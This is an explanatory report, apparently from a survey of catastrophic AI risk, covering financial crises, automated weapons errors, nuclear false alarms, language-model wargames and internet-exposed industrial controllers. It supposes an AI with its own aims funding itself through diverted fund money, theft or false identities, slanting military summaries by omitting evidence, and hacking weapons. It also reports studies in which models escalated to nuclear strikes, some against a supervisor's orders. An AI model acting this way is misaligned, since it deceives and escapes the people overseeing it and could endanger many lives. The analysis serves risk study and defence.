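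The evidence on suicide is more divided. *Austerity and health* reports about 7,950 more suicides in the European Union between 2007 and 2010 than earlier trends would have predicted. *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic and previous pandemics, epidemics and economic crises* reviewed 37 studies of suicide and the 2008 crisis, and 19 of them found a higher rate in the population as a whole. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that suicides fell in the American areas where unemployment rose most. Their method compares places with each other, so it would miss distress that affected the whole country equally. Comparisons with earlier trends can instead count suicides caused by other changes after 2007 as effects of the recession.

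The financial crisis may have done some of its worst harm far from the banks that failed. *How many infants likely died in Africa* (Friedman and Schady, 2013) uses records of 639,000 births in 30 African countries to estimate how infant deaths change with national income. Based on the growth that sub-Saharan Africa lost in the crisis, it estimates 28,000–50,000 extra infant deaths in 2009, most of them girls. Nobody counted these deaths, and the estimate depends on how much growth one thinks the region lost. The World Bank's *Infant mortality rates in Africa will increase by 30,000-50,000* explains that a much higher figure of 700,000 came from assuming a 22% collapse in output, which did not happen.

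### Could financial harm alone be a catastrophe?

The figure of 700,000 is the best reason to take the idea seriously. It is an extrapolation from ordinary downturns to an extreme one, so it may be badly wrong, but it suggests that a deep enough slump in poor countries could cause mass death without any weapon. For that to happen, an AI would have to cause a slump far worse than the one in 2008, and governments would have to fail to contain it.

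The worst slump in modern American history came close to that size. Between 1929 and 1933, output fell by almost 27% and unemployment rose from 3.2% to 25.2%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2007-2009 Recession*. Farms and factories were still there, and the economy eventually recovered, but people in the cities went hungry while farmers had food they could not sell.

Governments also have powers that no trader has. In March 1933, President Roosevelt closed every American bank for about a week and then reopened the sound ones. That June, Congress cancelled clauses that let lenders demand repayment in gold. Stock markets can stay shut much longer than banks. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading shares for more than four months in 1914, when the First World War began. People can go months without buying shares, but they need to pay for food every week, so an attacker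 who wanted to cause a catastrophe would also have to stop payments.

False records might be harder to deal with than falling prices. A central bank can lend a bank as much money as the bank needs, but it does not know which customer owns which deposit. If several banks lost reliable records at once, they could not safely let people withdraw money, and courts could take years to settle who owed what. People can still find ways to trade, as they did when a strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970. They went on paying each other with cheques that nobody could yet cash, and shopkeepers and pub owners knew which customers to trust. A modern supermarket does not know its customers that well, but a government could let everyone spend a fixed amount each week until the banks had rebuilt their records.

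An attacker might also strike again each time markets reopened. Rescues work partly because people expect the trouble to end, and repeated attacks would undermine that expectation. But they would also give investigators more evidence, and crises tend to lead to new defences, such as the circuit breakers that exchanges introduced after the 1987 crash (Federal Reserve History, *Stock Market Crash of 1987*). The attacker would have to find new weaknesses faster than defenders could fix them, and a capable AI might manage that for a while.

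In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) describes a broader threat in which no single harm has to be catastrophic. He argues that AI could cause several kinds of harm at once, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and that each could make the others worse by weakening society's ability to respond. Inequality can lead to unrest, repeated emergencies can exhaust governments, rich people may be protected from the damage and see no need to act, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. He gives the example of the Covid pandemic, which left Britain's health service with little capacity for anything else.

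A financial crisis would fit this argument well, although Bales does not discuss one at length. A crisis raises unemployment, uses up public money and gives people reasons to distrust institutions. If a government spends heavily to rescue its banks in March and a cyberattack cuts off electricity in April, it will have less money and fewer officials available to respond, and people will be more likely to believe a false rumour about the banks.

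Whether such harms spiral depends on how strongly each one contributes to the next, as with the forced sales described earlier. Bales worries most about feedback loops in which the effect shrinks slowly or not at all, but he doesn't estimate how strong the links are. He also chose to focus on cases that go badly, and acknowledges that a dramatic accident could instead lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

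His definition of catastrophe also goes beyond mass death and lasting collapse to include anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as a permanent dictatorship. The main routes to catastrophe he describes are extreme concentration of power and loss of human control over AI. A market crash could make either more likely, but his argument depends mostly on what people and AI systems do afterwards. It supports the claim that financial harm can worsen a catastrophe, but gives little support to the claim that it could be one by itself.

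### Money for other aims

An AI might simply want money, for instance to rent computers or pay people, and have no interest in damaging markets. Holden Karnofsky listed trading as one way his imagined AI copies could fund themselves. Such an AI would not need a crash and would probably prefer calm markets, since a crash would attract investigators and might wipe out its own investments.

Starting capital is the most obvious limit. An AI that began with $10,000 and doubled its money every year, which almost no investor manages for long, would need about 13 years to reach $100 million. At 20% a year, it would need about 50 years. Growth also gets harder as the sums increase, because larger orders move prices against the trader.

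Other traders would be looking for the same opportunities, often with equally good AI. If a share is worth $10.10 and trades at $10.00, the first program to detect the difference can buy at $10.00, but its purchases and those of its rivals soon raise the price to about $10.10. An AI far ahead of all its competitors might earn much more, until they caught up or copied its methods.

Brokers check their customers' identities, so an AI would have to trade through a person, a company or a false identity. Cryptocurrency wallets require no such check, but many of the exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money do.

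An AI could avoid some of these limits if it already managed other people's money. Bales notes that powerful people or companies may give AI systems a lot of power from the start. An investment fund's agent might control $1 billion through accounts that had passed every identity check, but it would still have to divert money without the fund's accountants noticing. Theft could also be much quicker than trading, as the cryptocurrency thefts described earlier show, although exchanges and police can sometimes freeze part of the stolen money.

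However, an AI might need only a few thousand dollars, which could rent a powerful computer for weeks or pay someone to run errands. It could earn that much by writing software. Market regulators look for distorted prices, and earning so little would not distort them. The companies that rent out computers and the banks that handle the payments would be more likely to notice what the AI was buying.

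## What happens when an automated defence system acts on a wrong signal?

An error in a trading program can lose money, but an air defence system that acts on a wrong radar signal can kill people within a minute. Some of these systems can already choose a target and fire without human approval. Most follow fixed rules and are much simpler than a modern AI agent, but their mistakes over decades show what can happen when software controls weapons.

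### From a radar signal to a missile

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an object 30 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 300 metres a second. A program compares its speed, height and course with those of known threats, and sends a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. No answer comes, so the program classifies the object as a missile and recommends firing. A person or another program makes the decision, and a launcher carries it out. All this has to happen within 100 seconds, before the object reaches the ship.

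Systems differ in how much control people have over the decision:

| Human control | If nobody does anything | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve | The system holds its fire | Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, in semi-automatic mode |
| A person may veto | The system fires | Patriot in automatic mode |
| No person takes part | The system fires | Trophy, an Israeli system that protects tanks from rockets |

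The last two modes exist because some attacks arrive very quickly. A rocket fired at a tank from 150 metres away arrives in about a second. Phalanx, an automatic gun that is a warship's last defence, is effective at about 1.5 kilometres. The missile in the example would cross that distance in five seconds. This leaves a person little time to veto the system's response. A commander still decides when to switch such a system on.

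The crew of a Patriot missile defence system usually has minutes to respond to an incoming missile. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to seven minutes for two types of Iraqi missile. According to the slides, a crew might prefer to fire when in doubt because a missile that gets through could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten.

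### Patriot in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In a third incident, an American fighter pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

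The Board found too little data to determine the exact causes, but it identified three failings. The radio system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust its software.

A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that several safeguards had failed together. Energy Daily reports that the aircraft's encrypted identification code did not work. The Tornado should also have been sending a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes the battery needed to read it. The software applied general criteria for anti-radiation missiles and did not account for the absence of Iraqi flights. The battery had about 60 seconds to decide, according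 to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). A person who must approve a shot in that time, and has only the computer's information, adds little protection.

Patriot's automatic mode was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the system engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would give about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong.

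Automation also had benefits. Patriot probably hit all nine missiles, and none of them caused damage or deaths. But after the F/A-18 was lost, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

### More recent mistakes

In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The ship uses Aegis, a combat system that can fire automatically. But Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation, published a year later, blamed a rapid series of mistakes and a history of rushed training and equipment failures. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials said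 the incident was preventable.

The war with Iran has produced both kinds of error. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. Radar had not detected it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The next day, Kuwaiti air defences apparently shot down three American fighters, whose six crew members all survived (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*). There is no public evidence that the first event led to the second, or that the Kuwaiti systems were in automatic mode. But a defender who has just missed a drone has a reason to fire sooner at the next unidentified object, which puts friendly aircraft at risk.

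People also make such mistakes without much help from software. According to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 on 4 December through what the military called "incorrect targeting". *'They just shot at a plane'* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Danish soldiers fired 43 shots at a supposed drone that may have been a passenger plane.

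In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had an earlier version of Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Involving a person in such decisions protects against some errors but introduces others.

### Three false nuclear alarms

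A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and the president might have had only three to seven minutes to order a response. Both superpowers relied on computers for the warning but left the decision to people. The table describes the best-known false alarms.

| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 26 September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | United States | Soviet Union |
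| Faulty input | A simulated attack reached the live display | A faulty chip changed zeros to 2s | Sunlight, probably reflected off high clouds |
| What screens showed | A mass attack, including over 200 missiles from submarines | 2 missiles, then 200, later 2,020 | One missile, then five |
| How long it lasted | Under six minutes | About 32 minutes, though staff doubted it much sooner | Under five minutes until the officer in charge judged it false |
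| Why people disbelieved it | Satellites and radars had detected nothing | The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers made no sense, and command posts saw different ones | Five missiles seemed too few, and the satellites were new |

In 1979, a false attack appeared on screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system. Other command posts also received data directly from the sensors, so within a minute they could see that something was wrong. Ten fighters took off anyway, as did the plane from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, without him on board.

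In a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on alert. But Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown was writing closer to the event, though he had reason to be reassuring.

Test software somehow passed its simulation to the live system, and NORAD could not reproduce the exact fault. The popular story that a technician loaded the wrong tape is a distortion, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

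The 1980 alarm came from a system meant to make warnings more reliable. To check its lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with other digits. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual. Bomber crews started their engines on 3 June and again on 6 June, when the fault returned.

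A Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describes a false missile alert on 3 June in which a flying command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. The duty officer at the Pentagon had called a conference of senior officers, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under the standard procedure, this conference also led the command post to prepare for take-off.

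At about 3 a.m. on one of these nights, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by phone that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in another call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball moved it to 3 June 1980 after the release of more documents. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip produced.

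In 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite falsely signalled an American missile launch while Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge. The satellite was watching the American missile fields at a shallow angle when it lined up with them and the sun, and clouds probably reflected sunlight towards it (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Petrov reported a false alarm, but according to a note in the reprint *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), the computer had already sent the alert to the general staff.

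Petrov later told TIME that he had put the chance of a real attack at 50-50. He doubted it mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. That reasoning would have failed against a small but real attack, and it would not have helped the Americans in 1979, whose screens showed hundreds of missiles. Checking a different kind of sensor is more reliable. The year after Petrov's false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began watching the missile fields from a second angle.

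A modern AI might have compared more sensors more quickly. But according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, this may have been the first such alignment since the satellites entered service. A program trained on their earlier data would therefore probably have had no example of it. Petrov drew on what he knew about war, which was not in the satellite data.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America. Only four incidents in that period led to a conference of senior officers, and none led to the final kind of conference, which would have included the president. The political scientist Scott Sagan, however, argued that the same faults could have been much more dangerous during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing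 missiles at the time.

### Could two automated forces start a war?

The defence analyst Paul Scharre and others have warned of a "flash war", in which two armed forces' weapons react to each other faster than people can step in, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash. Suppose one country's drones automatically fire at any radar that prepares to target them, and its neighbour's weapons automatically fire at the launch site of any attack. If a drone strays over the border and a radar targets it, the drone destroys the radar, the neighbour's weapons fire at the drone's base, and the base's defences fire back. Each rule seemed defensive to the people who wrote it, but together they start an exchange of fire before officers on either side understand what has happened.

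Whether the exchange grows depends on the size of each response, as with the forced sales in a crash. If each side answers every missile with two after 30 seconds, one missile becomes a volley of 64 in three minutes. If each side instead fires half as many missiles as it received, even a volley of eight soon dies out. The danger comes from giving software authority to strike back. Systems such as Phalanx and Trophy cannot sustain this kind of exchange by themselves, because they destroy incoming weapons and do not attack launch sites.

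Errors are easier to contain in markets than in war, because exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades. No outside authority can pause two opposing armies, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Leaders can telephone each other, but Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's complaint about the November 1979 alarm took five days to reach Washington.

In other ways, the comparison makes war look more likely than it is. Trading programs interact millions of times a day, while opposing forces rarely come close enough to fire at each other. A country that receives a false warning can also wait for a second sensor to confirm it, or for an explosion, if it believes its forces could survive a first strike. And people still make most decisions to attack. However, rare contact gives armies few chances to learn how an opponent's software will react, and rivals have strong reasons to keep the software's rules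 secret.

Human control slows a chain reaction but does not rule one out. After the alarms of 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces go on alert and respond in kind. According to the National Security Archive, an American official would not promise that this could not happen, and hoped that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Starting a bomber's engines protects it from attack, but an opponent may see this as preparation to attack.

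A flash war has never happened, as far as anyone knows. The most plausible version is a local clash between drones and air defences during a crisis, when both sides have switched on automatic modes because they expect an attack. Such a clash could kill many people and make leaders more willing to escalate, but under current arrangements, people would still have to decide to use nuclear weapons.

An army under attack cannot stop everything when it is unsure, as a stock exchange can. But it could copy another protection from markets, a fixed limit applied just before the system acts. For example, a battery might fire at most four missiles before a person has to approve more. This would contain a fault like Knight Capital's, but in a real attack by 20 missiles it could let some through.

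## Could an AI reach or sway military decisions through software?

A limit on how many missiles a battery may fire protects people only while nobody can change it. An AI that broke into a weapon's computers might remove the limit, or disable the sensors or the whole weapon. It could also influence officers without breaking in, by giving them advice they have no time to check.

### Breaking into weapons

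The best public evidence on break-ins comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 in which Pentagon teams acted as attackers. The teams found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested. Two people got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. The developers of another system had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test.

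Officials in charge of the weapons believed their systems were secure and discounted some of the test results, according to FedScoop's *Weapon systems widely vulnerable to hacking, GAO report says*. The testers sometimes started with information or access that an outsider would lack, but they had less time and money than a hostile government. GAO thought the Pentagon probably knew about only a fraction of the weaknesses.

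In a 2021 follow-up, GAO reported that the Pentagon was testing more and had better access to experts. But three of the five weapons contracts GAO examined had no cyber security requirements when the Pentagon signed them. A contractor has little reason to build in protection that the contract doesn't require, and adding it later costs more.

These findings are several years old, and most details of newer tests are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons in service are still vulnerable. AI models that find flaws in banking software could also look for flaws in weapons, though an attacker would first need the code or a way into the system. The armed forces already have that access and can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

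### Isolated nuclear systems

Nuclear command systems carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. Much of the American equipment is old and has no connection to the internet. Until 2019, one system that passes messages to those forces stored data on eight-inch floppy disks.

Isolation keeps out an attacker who has only an internet connection, but one could still get in through the updates people install or the parts outside companies make. The equipment can also fail without an attack. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut off a launch centre in Wyoming from 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour.

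The United States is now replacing its land-based missiles and much of its command equipment. Engineers can monitor and repair modern software more easily than older software, but modern systems usually have more code and more connections, and so more places for flaws. In 2022, GAO reported that the agency responsible for American warheads had not fully adopted basic cybersecurity practices for the computers in the weapons or in contact with them.

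Launching a missile requires authenticated orders and several people acting together. An intruder would probably find it easier to cut communications or create a false warning. In 1979 and 1980, wrong data reached commanders' screens without any attacker and caused false alarms. Officers recognised those alarms as false by checking other sensors, so an intruder would have to deceive several independent systems in the same way. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this, but governments would probably keep such a break-in secret.

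### Language models as national leaders

To study what advice AI might give in a crisis, researchers have had language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight countries over 14 days, with the same model running all eight. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences.

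They tested five models in three starting situations: no conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times. The table shows the results for the situation with no initial conflict.

| Model | Violent but non-nuclear, share of actions | Nuclear, share of actions | Nuclear attacks per run, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 |
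| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 20.4 |

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. It once explained a simulated nuclear attack by saying: "We have it! Let's use it." The gap between it and the finished GPT-4 suggests that this training makes a large difference. But some of the trained models also occasionally used nuclear weapons, and Rivera and colleagues could not predict when a model would suddenly escalate.

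All five models escalated at the start and built up their armed forces. In every situation, their average escalation was higher at the end than at the beginning, but most of these increases were small enough to be due to chance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 2025 with 12 newer models. Some of the newer models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and models that reasoned longer were no safer.

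Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues made the most useful comparison with people. They gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same crisis. The models and the experts agreed on much of the general approach, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected their choices. Telling a model that its team consisted of pacifists, or of aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference, which makes such a model a poor guide to how an actual opponent would behave.

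### A tournament between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

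Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The table shows how many of those times it went at least as far as each step.

| Step reached, out of 14 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used nuclear weapons on the battlefield | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threatened an all-out nuclear attack | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Fought an all-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

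At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led opponents to de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between scenarios. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models, but in games with a deadline it used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. A safety test without a deadline would not have revealed this nuclear use.

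Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents. Payne gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of turning into something more extreme, to imitate misunderstandings and technical faults. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered strikes on military targets only, and an accident turned them into all-out war. If the chance is 10% each time, ten such actions carry a 65% chance of at least one accident. A leader who intends to stop just short of disaster may therefore fail.

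### How far to trust the games

The rules of Payne's game may explain part of the aggression. The country that took the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. For example, a country that demonstrated a nuclear weapon gained ground if the other only moved troops. A big enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could have learned that escalation gained territory. In a real crisis, a nuclear demonstration might bring in other countries or drive away the leader's own allies.

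The wording of a prompt can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where only one of two countries had nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part once the question was presented as a move in an academic game. The experiment then varied only the language of the instructions, which should not change the advice, and a model was less likely to recommend a strike when the instructions were in Japanese.

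In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame, in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. The cause could be the training data, the instructions or the rules, and each would need a different remedy.

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation, where nobody dies. Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling their models that the actions would have real consequences. Human players also know they are in a game, so comparing models with Lamparth's experts is more informative than comparing them with real leaders, who have avoided nuclear war since 1945.

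The games are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, but better evidence that a model's restraint in one situation does not guarantee restraint in another. Matlin (2026) similarly argues in *Position* that armed forces should use open-ended wargames to look for faults in AI advisers, but should not base plans or policy on games run by language models unless somebody has made a case for their safety that others can check.

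A person relying on a language model's advice to decide on a nuclear strike is a more realistic concern than a model making the decision itself. No country is known to let a model decide, and Payne says nobody proposes it.

### How armed forces use AI now

The American military uses AI to search drone footage for possible targets, and it uses commercial language models for both classified and unclassified work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that these models run inside Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, and on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. A task force was training sailors to build agents in July, but in September one official complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox, so access probably varies between units.

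An AI system's advice can come close to being a decision when people have little time to check it. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had spent about 20 seconds checking each person marked as a target in Gaza by an AI system called Lavender, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed the account and said the system was only a database for comparing intelligence. If the report is accurate, a list of 200 people would include about 20 mistakes, and an officer would have just over an hour to check it.

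An AI with aims of its own could exploit the same haste. Suppose two satellites show an enemy preparing missiles, and a third shows that the preparations are part of a routine exercise. The AI could leave out the third satellite's evidence and write a summary that contains no false statements but might persuade a general to attack. No such case is known, and a general with a second source of information could catch the omission.

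That second source is less useful if it relies on the same model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Vincent that depending on a single model had been a mistake. He worried about falling behind if that model stopped being the best, but using several models also makes it less likely that one flaw will mislead every headquarters at once.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

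The single model was Claude, and Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. Within a week, Hegseth formally declared its models a supply chain risk, and his department then ordered their removal within 180 days. By September, Michael said, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models.

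Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel decision under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks it probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

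Both sides say they are worried about failures that could kill people. Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The appeals court majority gave weight to Hegseth's fear that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. The armed forces could reduce the risk of a shutdown by testing in advance what a model refuses to do and keeping a backup, but neither step would make an unreliable weapon safe.

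Under an "any lawful use" contract, the law and Pentagon policy set the limits, rather than the supplier. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made similar statements.

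The agreement with China is narrower because it covers only the decision itself. Suppose one program reports a missile launch, a language model summarises the evidence, and another model lists three responses and recommends one. A president with six minutes to decide picks the recommended response. A human made the decision, but software supplied almost everything he knew about it. The 2022 promise also covers the information that leads to a decision, though it doesn't specify how thoroughly a person must check that information.

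All of these promises are political statements, and no inspector can check whether a country keeps them. They also do not rule out using AI in conventional attacks, some of which could endanger an enemy's nuclear forces and tempt the enemy to use those forces before losing them. A promise to keep humans in control does not protect against an intruder who falsifies the information those humans see.

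The military shows no sign of wanting to give AI the final decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help his command handle information faster but must never make the decisions. But the faster AI works, the more officers will depend on summaries they cannot check in time.

### War and extinction

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), RAND researchers described ways AI could lead to a war but considered them unlikely. Michael Vermeer, whose RAND team studied AI and extinction, explained in *Scientific American* why a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The smoke from burning cities would block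 less sunlight than the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs.

Critics replied that this is little comfort because the conclusion depends on people surviving a nuclear winter, in which smoke cools the planet and ruins harvests. An AI that wanted to kill everyone could also attack the survivors in other ways. Defenders of the study answered that RAND had deliberately limited it to the question of extinction and had not tried to play down the horrors of nuclear war.

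A nuclear war could cause mass death without causing human extinction. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people within about two years. Their figure assumes that burning cities would send up about 150 million tonnes of soot, which some scientists think is far too much. Even a small fraction of that death toll would be a catastrophe. An AI could help start such a war without controlling any missiles if its advice persuaded a leader to launch.

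## How much critical infrastructure can be reached over networks?

Water companies, power companies and factories use industrial control systems, computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power switches. Some of these computers accept connections from anywhere on the internet, so an AI may be able to reach them even if it cannot reach weapons such as missiles. Nobody knows what share of the world's critical infrastructure an outsider could reach, but scans and audits provide some evidence.

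### Why there is no single percentage

Nobody can calculate what percentage of critical infrastructure is reachable over networks, because nobody has a list of all the equipment. It belongs to many owners, including tens of thousands of drinking water systems in the United States alone. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, a study for the security company Bitsight, looked for the number of control devices in each country and found that such totals rarely exist. He used industrial energy consumption as a rough substitute. Britain had 2,600 exposed internet addresses and Portugal had 1,100, but by his figures Portugal had four times as many as Britain per unit of industrial energy consumption.

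Researchers also disagree about what to count. Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* reports 179 exposed devices, while Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* reports nearly 20 million. Comparitech looked only for suspected control devices that used one communication protocol on its usual channel. Palo Alto Networks and its partners counted anything related to operational technology, a broad term for hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes.

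Most connections are private. A power company may link its control room to its substations through its own cables, which outsiders cannot see or count. An intruder who gets into the company's network may still be able to use them.

### How a scan finds a controller

Suppose a pumping station has a controller, a small computer that reads the water pressure and switches the pump on and off. It uses Modbus, a common protocol that lets one machine read and change values in another without a password. A scanning company's program works through the roughly four billion addresses in the internet's older numbering system. At the pumping station's address, it tries to connect on the port that Modbus normally uses. If the connection succeeds, the program sends a harmless Modbus request, and the reply may include the controller's maker, model and software version. The company stores the reply in a database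 its customers can search.

The Modbus request is needed because other programs may use the same channel. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) found that about 23 times as many addresses had the right channels open as replied in an industrial protocol.

A correct reply shows only that the device is internet-exposed, meaning it answers connections from the public internet. The scanner does not try to change anything, and its results usually don't show whether the controller runs a city's water supply or a greenhouse.

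In *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) searched the database of the scanning company Shodan. Mladenov and colleagues used data from a rival company, Censys, and removed suspected decoys. Censys also publishes its own count, most recently in *2026 State of the Internet* (2026).

| Source | What it counted | Date | Worldwide | United States |
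|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Devices using 15 protocols | 2025 | 68,243 | Not given here |
| Mladenov and colleagues | Devices using 17 protocols, without suspected decoys | April 2024 | 119,534 | About 35,000 |
| Censys | Machines running industrial control services or tools | Early 2026 | About 134,000 | Over 40,000 |
| Umbelino | Addresses using 15 protocols, per month | 2025 | About 180,000 | Not given here |

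The United States has by far the most exposed devices in both counts that the table breaks down by country. Turkey comes second, with fewer than 10,000, and Mladenov and colleagues rank Italy, Spain and South Korea next. According to Censys, Europe's share of the total fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026, so the region now has about as many exposed devices as the United States.

Repeated warnings have not reduced the total number of exposed devices, which rose by about 4% between 2024 and 2026. They may have reduced exposure for particular products. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) examined four products that Iranian hackers had reportedly targeted or shown interest in. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the number of exposed devices fell for all four, by 3% to 31%.

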